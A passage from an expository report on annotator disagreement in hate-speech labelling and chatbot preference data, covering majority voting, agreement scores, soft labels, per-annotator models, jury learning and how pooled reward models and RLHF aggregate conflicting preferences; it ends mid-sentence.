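Participants first stated their ethnicity and gender and whether they had a disability, then noted how these had affected their lives. Next they rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, attached labels such as "gender", "class" or "native language", and explained the connection.

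The relevant part of a person's background changed with the text. One Black woman cited her gender when criticising the job advertisement and her ethnicity when criticising the beauty product. Two people could also read the same words very differently, in ways that a fixed demographic profile would not have explained. A promise of "flawless fairness" made one woman feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

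Some participants reconsidered their judgements. One called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. Others recognised gaps in their own knowledge, for instance about disability. But some wrote only a word or two, and one attached the label "gender" to a comment mainly about income, so a team that analysed only the labels would have misread her.

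The study shows what such explanations can contain, but not whether they improve a dataset. The researchers had no comparison group, did not measure how often people changed their minds, and did not train a model on the results. They also chose texts with obvious cues about discrimination, so ordinary items might prompt less reflection. Participants took 32 minutes on average, which at £9 an hour comes to about £2.40 per text, although annotators would not need to repeat the introductory steps for every item.

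Taking part was also hard for some people. One man found it emotional to recall his childhood, and a White woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another participant was uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she was reassured about what would happen to her data. Removing names does not fully protect people, because someone could combine ethnicity, disability and a personal story to identify who wrote an answer. The evaluator noticed the same kind of risk in the model's reply.

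Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally difficult cases. Even in those cases, a team should first consider whether an ordinary reason would be enough. The evaluator can describe the register, and the Australian annotator can explain the slur, without disclosing anything about themselves. Questions about background are easier to justify when a judgment depends on personal experience, and annotators should be able to skip them without losing pay.

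## Combining labels: majority vote and its alternatives

Annotators may still disagree after explaining and discussing their labels. A company that wants to train a filter then has to decide how to handle the conflicting labels, and most teams take a majority vote.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose 30% of a population would call a certain kind of post hateful, and a team picks three people at random to label each post. The minority view wins when at least two of the three hold it, which happens with probability

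$$3(0.3)^2(0.7)+(0.3)^3\approx 0.22$$

The table repeats the calculation for larger panels and adds the chance that nobody on the panel holds the view.

| Annotators per post | Posts on which the 30% view wins | Posts on which no annotator holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 34% |
| 5 | 16% | 17% |
| 11 | 8% | 2% |

A team that pays for more annotators therefore hears from the minority more often but assigns the minority's label to fewer posts. This helps on factual questions, because a larger panel is more likely to outvote independent mistakes, but a vote count does not distinguish mistakes from minority opinions.

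Even the 22% does the minority little good, because its wins depend on who happened to be on each panel. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that two sentences containing the same phrase can get opposite labels if different people judged them. A filter can't tell from the text who the judges were, so it can learn only that such posts are labelled hateful about 22% of the time. If it then picks the likelier label, it will leave all of them up. Training is in effect another majority vote. A reward model pools conflicting preferences in a similar way, but without an explicit vote.

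Averaging weakens a minority view without deleting it. If 30% of annotators would label a post "hate" (1) and the rest "not hate" (0), the expected average is 0.3 for a panel of any size, and larger panels tend to get closer to 0.3. Applying a cutoff of 0.5 to that average, however, gives the same result as a majority vote. On a rating scale, an average also reflects strength of feeling. If three people rate a post 1, 1 and 5 for harm, the majority rating is 1 and the average is 2.3. But an average may match nobody's opinion. A panel split evenly between 1 and 5 averages 3, the same as a panel whose members are all neutral.

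### Why a high agreement score can mislead

Teams often judge the quality of a dataset by how well its annotators agree. A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement a team observes, $D_o$, with the disagreement it would expect if the same labels had fallen at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. Researchers usually want a score well above the middle of that range. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), for instance, counts 0.667 as moderate agreement and 0.8 as strong.

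A team can reach such a threshold by dropping its best-informed annotator. Suppose three annotators label 100 posts. Two of them mark the same 20 posts as hate. The third knows some slurs that they don't, so she marks those 20 posts and 30 more. On those 30 posts, two of the three pairs of annotators disagree, which makes $D_o$ 0.20. Shuffling the labels would give a $D_e$ of about 0.42, so alpha is 0.53. If the team drops the third annotator, alpha rises to 1, even though the dataset now misses the 30 posts that only she recognised as hate.

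In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of text, although the task and guidelines stayed the same. The variation came mainly from who was on the annotation team, not from the texts. A project under pressure to report a high alpha could therefore choose annotators who are likely to agree, or remove those who agree least with the rest.

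Easy posts can produce high agreement scores, and so can detailed rules, as Röttger and colleagues showed. Munir and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that high scores require a team to eliminate divergent annotators or labels. Still, readers can't tell from a score alone how the team achieved it, so the team should also publish the number of people it dropped and the score before it dropped them.

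### Whom the majority label misses

An early study, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021), compared majority labels with each annotator's own labels on eight yes-or-no tasks from three datasets. It measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. For disgust in online posts, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. On a sentiment task, it was also below 0.3 for more than 450 of 1,481 annotators. For joy, by contrast, the majority label matched most annotators about equally well.

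Some of these annotators were probably careless, as Prabhakaran and colleagues accept. But each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, which makes agreement look better than it is. On the sentiment task, average kappa was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. That gap was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference.

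More recently, Muhumuza and colleagues looked at where annotators disagree in HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts and on 950 test posts. On 405 of those 950 posts (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", so the annotators differed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. If disagreements were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, each pair would account for at most a third.

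Annotators split on 67.9% of posts labelled offensive, compared with 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal.

The annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their labels. Among pairs who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive", 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. Misreading therefore does not explain these splits well. The annotators seem to have noticed the same things but judged them differently. The dataset has only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, so it can't show whether these differences reflect culture or personal habit.

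### Five ways to handle the same ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how different ways of handling disagreement among raters change a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot replies to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies. The replies came from a small model without safety training, which was sometimes given instructions, such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

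About three people rated each reply, and on average they gave different ratings 85.3% of the time. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. People within the same group also disagreed a lot, with an alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group measured.

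The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings, using DPO in most of the tests. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time.

One test trained models on ratings from different groups, using equal numbers from each. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Yet Black and conservative participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants had. GPT-4o-mini scored the models for emotional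 awareness, so the lower scores may mean only that it rates emotional awareness differently from Black and conservative participants.

Another test compared rating scales. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. The often-quoted 22% advantage for five points comes from the ratio of 0.242 to 0.198. The researchers created the three-point and yes-or-no ratings by converting the five-point ones, so nobody used the shorter scales. They also left the neutral ratings out of the yes-or-no version, so it had less data as well as less detail.

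The remaining comparison concerned disagreement itself. The table gives the results for toxicity, with the largest number of labels each method could supply.

| Method | What the model learned from | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every person's rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to a point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
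| Random choice | One person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only replies that everyone rated the same | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 versus 0.158). The unaggregated data had about three times as many labels, and a model may improve simply because it has more to train on. But averaging left the same number of labels as majority voting and still achieved most of the extra reduction, so the additional data can't be the main explanation. Having too little data could well explain the poor result for full consensus, which discarded about 85% of the replies.

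Majority voting was also at a disadvantage because three people choosing among five ratings often give three different answers, such as 1, 3 and 4. No rating is then the most common, and breaking the tie at random amounts to picking one person's rating. This probably explains why majority voting did hardly better than random choice. A vote between two labels would not have this problem, so the 53% may not apply to ordinary hate-speech labelling.

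The experiment also measured toxicity rather than representation. A model can become politer without reflecting any minority's view, and people who found a blunt reply harmless may like the new model less. To test representation, the researchers would have needed to ask each group what it thought of the trained models' answers. The experiment does show that, on a five-point scale, a team loses useful information when it keeps only one of the ratings people gave. Averaging recovers most of it but hides who disagreed.

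The training method mattered even more. With toxicity and emotional awareness combined in one dataset, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO lowered it by only 0.020.

### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the whole vote. For the post with the Australian slur, it would be 20% "hate" and 80% "not hate". The filter takes the text as input and gives a probability $p_k$ for each label $k$. During training, it pays a penalty that depends on the annotators' shares, $q_k$:

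$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

The penalty is lowest when the filter's probability for each label equals the share of annotators who chose it. After training on many similar posts, the filter should give a new post like them about a 20% probability of being hateful.

A team can get the same result by copying each post once per annotator and giving each copy one annotator's vote, because the average penalty over the copies is the sum above. Basile and colleagues describe copying as the easiest form of what they call strong perspectivism, in which a team keeps all the labels through training or testing. In weak perspectivism, a team collects many labels but reduces them to one.

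Soft labels can record only the views of the annotators who labelled the post. With three annotators per post, a view that 30% of people hold will be missing from about 34% of the labels. A filter trained on these labels can partly make up for this by learning from many similar posts, but a rare slur may appear only once or twice. Soft labels also don't record which annotators disagreed.

### Predicting each annotator separately

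An annotator-level model takes a text and predicts how each annotator would label it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three designs. One trains a separate model for every annotator, which is slow. Another has a single model produce a list of labels, one per annotator. Their preferred design shares most of the model among all the annotators but gives each a small output layer, called a head. The shared part learns to represent text using everyone's labels, while each head learns how one person tends to label.

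For the slur post, five heads might give probabilities of "hate" of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.90. The company could treat these as a four-to-one vote against "hate". It could also see that the 0.90 came from the head for the Australian annotator, or send the post to a human moderator because the predictions differ so much.

On seven tasks involving hate speech and emotions, this kind of model predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels alone. Its uncertainty also matched real disagreement among annotators more closely. A team can therefore keep individual labels without losing accuracy. But accuracy was measured against majority labels, so the result does not show that the model predicted minority views any better.

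Muhumuza and colleagues tried all three kinds of training on HateXplain, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. They measured accuracy against the majority label.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on split posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
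| Average confidence in errors at the hate/offensive boundary | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

They conclude that no change in training can recover the information lost in the majority vote, and that teams must change how they collect labels. They suggest replacing the distinction between hateful and offensive with a graduated scale of harm.

Low accuracy on split posts is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. Among panels of three that split two to one, the majority says "hateful" with probability

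$$\frac{3(0.6)^2(0.4)}{3(0.6)^2(0.4)+3(0.6)(0.4)^2}=0.6$$

A model with a perfect estimate of public opinion would therefore score only 60% on such posts. Accuracy of about 58% might be close to the best possible, because the labels depend partly on chance. This supports the complaint about the labels but is little evidence of whether soft labels preserve minority views.

The confidence figures are more useful. The model trained on majority labels was confident in its mistakes. The model with a head per annotator was much less confident in its own, so its confidence scores would help a platform choose posts for human review. Its very poor performance on offensive posts is a weakness, since the other models did much better on the same labels. This may be partly because the researchers averaged the predictions of all 106 heads to get an answer, which can hide a minority view that an individual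 head had learned.

Training hundreds of heads also takes a lot of compute. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead grouped annotators who tended to agree and trained on one set of labels per group. This worked better than both majority voting and modelling every annotator, and took less compute than the latter. Such grouping could still absorb a lone expert into a cluster of people who mostly agree with her but don't know the slur.

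### Jury learning

Predicting individual votes does not determine whose votes should count. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the developer decides this openly by filling twelve seats on an imaginary jury.

The system needs a dataset with individual labels and some information about each annotator. The developer supplies a post and a description of the jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the post and averages their ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result. It also reports how often the juries disagreed with one another and the smallest change in membership that would reverse the decision.

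Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4 and the company removes posts that average above 1. The system predicts that Aboriginal Australian jurors would give the slur post 2.5 on average and other jurors 0.5. With three Aboriginal jurors out of twelve, the average is exactly 1 and the post stays up. With four, it is 1.17 and the post comes down. The company must therefore defend its choice of three or four seats, whereas the result of an ordinary vote would have depended on who happened to sign up for the work.

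Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 comments, each with five ratings from a pool of 17,280 annotators. Its predictions of individual ratings on new comments were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals.

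They also asked 18 moderators from sites such as Reddit and Discord to design juries for an invented platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original annotator pool, and using them changed 14% of the system's decisions. That figure measures how much the choice of jurors affected decisions. Finding out whether the new decisions were better would require asking the people affected.

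A developer can only choose jurors from the annotators in the data. The system does not fill a seat from a group with too few annotators, so a company with one Aboriginal annotator could not run the jury described above.

### People these models predict badly

Most of a platform's users did not label its training data. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether models can predict the labels of people who were not among the main annotators. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa, another small language model, on texts it had not seen. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

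| Dataset | No information about the user | Demographics only | Demographics and a few of the user's labels | A few of the user's labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.550 | 0.534 |
| Abuse about Brexit | 0.567 | 0.558 | 0.544 | 0.512 |
| Hate speech | 0.688 | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.692 |
| Offensiveness | 0.665 | – | – | 0.665 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 0.340 | 0.400 | 0.420 | 0.434 |

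Information about the user made almost no difference to predictions on two datasets and made them worse on two others. Predictions improved only on DICES, perhaps because its raters all judged the same conversations, which gave the model many opinions on each one to compare.

Lo and colleagues also told two chat models to answer as a person of a certain age, gender or nationality. They write that this consistently helped, but their figures are mixed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.529 to 0.484 on irony and from 0.593 to 0.515 on hate speech. Showing Llama five of the user's earlier labels usually worked better, though on the Brexit data it reduced the score from 0.502 to 0.330. Newer models may do better, but a model that knows only someone's demographics will still tend to predict their group's typical answer, or a stereotype of it.

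Algorithms have particular trouble predicting the labels of people with unusual views. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found that error rose with how often a person disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error grew by 2.5% of the square of the scale's full range. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error of 30 points to about 34.

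Methods meant to preserve dissent tend to work worst for dissenters. This is probably because a model with few labels from each person infers the missing ones from similar people's labels, and few people are similar to a dissenter. Some of the effect may be noise, since careless annotators also disagree with everyone and are impossible to predict, and the study did not measure how consistently each person labelled. Asking annotators to label some items twice would help distinguish dissenters from careless annotators.

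Lowmanstone and colleagues found that people who had labelled fewer texts were not significantly harder to predict. This doesn't show that sparse data is harmless, because they compared people who had given different amounts of data and did not test what happens when one person's data is removed. A model also can't learn what someone thinks of a slur from their labels on a few ordinary posts that don't contain it. A team that cares about a particular kind of disagreement will usually learn more by having more of the relevant people label the relevant posts than by improving its model of existing annotators.

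### Keeping individual labels private

All of these methods except averages and soft labels need records of which annotator gave which label. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to release each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and to add demographic information when they can do so responsibly. Users of the dataset can then choose how to combine the labels.

Anonymous labels can still expose the people who gave them, as can the personal explanations in reflexive annotating. Readers can learn a good deal about someone from a long record of their judgments on political or religious posts. The jury interface illustrates this risk, since a developer can open a juror's profile and see their background and every label they gave. A team could publish individual labels without demographics, report results only for reasonably large groups and let outside researchers apply for the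 rest. That would make jury learning harder for outsiders, and it would hurt small groups most, because their members are the easiest to identify and the most likely to be outvoted.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who share less data are unlikely to get much worse predictions, which would be good for privacy. They add that a correlation can't confirm their suggestion.

### Deciding in the end

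A platform that keeps every label must still remove the slur post or leave it up. What it gains is the freedom to choose a rule that fits the decision. Suppose the company thinks that leaving up a hateful post is five times as bad as removing a harmless one. If it treats the share of annotators who said "hate", $q$, as the probability that the post is hateful, it should remove the post whenever

$$5q > 1-q, \quad\text{or}\quad q>\tfrac{1}{6}$$

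If one vote in five is enough to remove a post, the slur post comes down. This kind of rule suits posts that all annotators can judge about equally well. It suits the slur post less well, because the share of annotators who object depends on how many know the word. For such posts, the company has more reason to consult people who know the word, either directly or through a jury.

Some dissenting labels should not count. Lo and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier researchers that a hate-speech filter trained on the labels of white supremacists would hurt the people it should protect. No formula for combining labels can identify such cases, so someone has to decide which labels to exclude and explain why. If the company keeps the original labels, it can apply a different rule later without having the posts labelled again.

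## Fitting one reward to conflicting preferences

A company that filters posts has to choose a rule for combining people's labels. A developer who trains a chat assistant on people's comparisons can overlook that choice, because fitting one reward model to all the comparisons combines them automatically. The resulting ranking follows a voting rule called the Borda count, and the top-ranked response is not always the one most people prefer.

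### What a pooled reward measures

The standard reward formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is $P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$. It treats disagreement as noise around one shared ranking. If 60% of people prefer A to B, and these are the only two responses compared, the best fit is $r(A)-r(B)=\ln(60/40)\approx0.41$. The fit would be the same if every person chose A 60% of the time. With only two responses, the one that most people prefer always gets the higher reward.

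With three or more responses, each response's single score has to fit all of its comparisons at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted reward then ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, which gives a response one point each time a person ranks it above another response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can give each response any score, and a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a single best fit.

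The reasoning is simplest without the penalty. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted win rate, so the responses that win more often must have higher rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

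Suppose 100 people rank three replies to the grieving user. A is practical and secular, B mentions faith, and C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty people rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. If a reply gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, A gets 120 points, B gets 140, and C gets 40. The pooled reward therefore puts B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

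The fitted rewards are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They describe every pair badly:

| Pair | People who prefer the first reply | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A pooled reward can therefore depart from majority rule. Here it ranks B, the minority's first choice, highest because everyone finds B at least tolerable. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, which can give bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. If the developer first replaces each pair's votes with a majority label, A wins both its comparisons and comes first.

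B's victory also depends on C, since A would win if the developer compared only A and B. A developer who happens to sample C, a worse version of B, therefore reverses the result without changing anyone's opinion. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, which often produce many versions of one answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but a developer must still decide which responses count as similar.

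Annotators could also change the outcome by lying. If A's sixty supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B would fall to 80 points, C would rise to 100, and A would win with 120. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Real reward models only approximate the Borda count. They have to score replies they have never seen, so they can't give each reply an independent score. According to Halpern and colleagues, this restriction can even make a model rank one reply above another when every annotator prefers the second.

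### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison shows which response a person prefers but not how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose assistant helps American students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a scheme for low-income students. Most are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. The richer students gain a little, while the poorer ones may never learn how they could afford college.

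Suppose 80% of the students gain 0.1 from the other content and nothing from the grant information, while 20% gain 1 from the grant information and nothing from the other content. The grant information is worth 0.20 on average and the other content only 0.08. Yet if everyone chooses the answer they prefer, the other content wins by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression recovers the average from ratings on a reliable common scale, but in practice people use rating scales differently.

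Comparisons do carry some information about strength of preference, because people who barely care choose less consistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their model. Each user $i$ has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(x)-u_i(y))\big)$$

$\eta$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but this report uses Halpern and colleagues' $\eta$ to avoid confusion with the KL penalty.) If people choose their worst option over their best 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6. At that value, someone whose utilities for two options differ by 0.1 picks the better one about 61% of the time.

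This information is often not enough. If the gains stay the same but about 19% of students need the grant information and 81% slightly prefer the other content, the comparisons split almost exactly in half, because the minority's strong preferences offset the majority's weak ones. The comparisons would also split in half if no student had a preference. A developer with one anonymous comparison per student therefore cannot know that the grant information is still worth more than twice as much on average.

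Asking each person more than one question can help a developer identify the different types of preference in a population, because it shows which answers tend to come from the same people. A reward model that pools the answers anonymously ignores these links. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the types, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Response times, or choices of the best of three options, can also provide clues about these types.

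### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a method's *distortion*, a term from voting theory:

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{average utility of the best permitted model}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

The best permitted model is the one a developer could train if they knew everyone's utilities, under the same limit on how far it can move from the starting model. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, users get half the average utility the best permitted model would give them.

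Gölz and colleagues compare standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two models instead of fitting a reward. It looks for a model whose responses no permitted rival can beat in more than half of comparisons. Their results for large $\eta$, with unlimited data, are as follows.

| Method | No limit on moving from the starting model | With a KL limit |
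|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least about $\eta/2$ | at least about $\eta/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |

At $\eta=4.6$, the exact guarantee for Nash learning is 2.34. The upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is the square of that, about 5.5. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they do not measure how much utility a typical assistant loses.

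The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the replies people compared and the replies the model tends to write. Suppose $\eta=10$ and there are three replies. Almost everyone values the excellent reply at 1, the passable one at 0.1 and the eccentric one at 0, but three users in 10,000 value the eccentric reply at 1 and the others at 0. The excellent reply appears in the data 20,000 times as often as either of the others, so nearly all the evidence about those two comes from comparisons with it. Both almost always lose these comparisons, but the eccentric reply wins slightly more often because a few users prefer it, so it gets a higher reward than the passable one.

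This would not matter if the model could give the excellent reply. But suppose the starting model almost never writes it and writes the other two equally often. A KL limit can then prevent RLHF from making the excellent reply common, while still allowing it to shift probability between the other two. RLHF then trains the model to give the eccentric reply, worth 0.0003 on average, instead of the passable one, worth about 0.1.

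Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that RLHF is a decent "utilitarian aligner", meaning it does reasonably well on average utility. They add a step called reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards before training the language model. They also measure the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model's output by $B$, an upper bound on the logarithm of how much more common a reply is in the data than in the output. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is then roughly $\eta B$. Because $B$ is a logarithm, a thousandfold mismatch corresponds to a $B$ of only about 7. If the compared replies come from the starting model, the distortion is at most a constant times $\eta$, which is the best possible rate.

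The two papers are compatible, since Gölz and colleagues left the matched case open. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually fail merely because users disagree. That seems right when a developer samples pairs of replies independently from the model it is about to train, but less certain when the developer reuses a public dataset such as PRISM, whose replies came from 21 other models.

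Negatively correlated sampling also breaks the assumption, because each reply depends on the ones before it. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded when the replies in a pair are correlated. That is a worst case, however, and experiments by Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models generally learned more from the varied sets. Developers would do better to use the varied sets than to go back to four near-identical replies, and they could check the trained model with the people whose views the sets were meant to include.

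The average can also be high when one group gets nothing. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a varied population.

### Keeping more than one reward

The three replies to the grieving user show how the remedies differ. Suppose each person's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second 0.5 and their last 0. Suppose also that everyone answers comparisons according to their ranking and that there is no KL penalty.

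| Method | Reply the assistant gives | Utility for the 60 | Utility for the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | always A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| One pooled reward | always B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Several rewards, one drawn at random | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Maximising the worst-off group's utility | A a third of the time, B two thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
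| A separate reward for each group | A to the 60, B to the 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee but the lowest average, and it always gives the forty their last choice. Only the last method gives everyone their favourite, but it requires information about who is asking.

**Distributional rewards.** Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as annotators' income, may affect their judgements. They tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict without data on who had judged what. Ranking responses by a score near the bottom of their range also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, prompts that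 trick a model into helping with something harmful.

A cautious rule suits a dangerous request better than a disputed one. Most students have no use for information about the Pell Grant, so it would get mostly low scores and a few very high ones, and the rule would avoid it. The method can show that people may disagree, but someone must still decide how to handle the disagreement.

Another approach fits several reward models so that the share of models scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Halpern and colleagues describe a version that needs neither annotators' identities nor predefined groups. An assistant can then draw one reward model at random, as in the table, or show the user several answers. Showing both A and B would let the grieving user choose, but would make the reply longer.

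In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one system that responds differently to different groups, even if the groups overlap. The system keeps a set of response probabilities for each group and answers a user by mixing the sets for all the groups that user belongs to. Each new comparison updates the probabilities for every group that includes the person who made it. Under the same model of choice, the method's guarantee for every group approaches the one Nash learning gives for the whole population.

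They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They compared results for six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age and coffee expertise. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, and 1.12 when coffees were chosen at random. That group therefore got about 93% of the utility of its own best single policy with the new method, compared with 78% under ordinary Nash learning. Training one policy for everyone raised average utility but left the worst-served group worse off than random choice.

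In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. Distortion for the worst-served group fell from 1.36 to 1.07. Both tests used only a few fixed options, and the second involved no people, so they provide little evidence about open-ended conversation.

Developers using this method must know the groups in advance and be able to recognise their members when they use the assistant. The method chooses the same mixture for everyone with the same group memberships, so it doesn't account for disagreement among them. Reaching a given accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users also requires about ten times as many users overall as it does for one that makes up 10%. Brodkey and colleagues picked the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, which would be more contentious if the groups were based on religion or ethnicity.

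**Protecting the worst-off group.** MaxMin-RLHF also fits a reward $r_g$ for each group $g$, but trains one model for everyone. It seeks the model that does best for whichever group does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that this protects small minorities poorly. They repeated an earlier experiment with film reviews in which the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the model served it nearly as well as the majority. A smaller group provides too few comparisons to learn its reward accurately, so training can maximise a reward that doesn't match the group's preferences.

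In their remedy, all groups share one layer of the reward model, and each group has its own small set of weights. The shared layer learns from everyone what makes a reply clear or accurate, so the minority's few comparisons are needed only for learning how its priorities differ. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this improved the win rate over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%. The method assumes the developer knows each annotator's group or can find the groups by clustering. It may also help less when a group values something that no other group does.

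Preference comparisons alone cannot show which group is worst off, because adding the same number to all of a group's rewards leaves its Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. To compare groups, a developer has to decide what counts as zero for each one, for example by measuring gains over the starting model.

Helping the worst-off group can also greatly reduce everyone else's welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise that maximises average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. If no group in the table could fall below 0.6, the assistant would give A 20% of the time and B 80%. The sixty would get 0.6, the forty 0.8, and the average would be 0.68. The method requires someone to set the limit, and it assumes that the developer already knows each person's or group's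 preferences and can write them as weighted sums of fixed features.

**Personal rewards.** Personalisation goes further and learns a reward for each user. Few users supply enough comparisons to train a separate model, so developers can combine $K$ shared rewards using personal weights:

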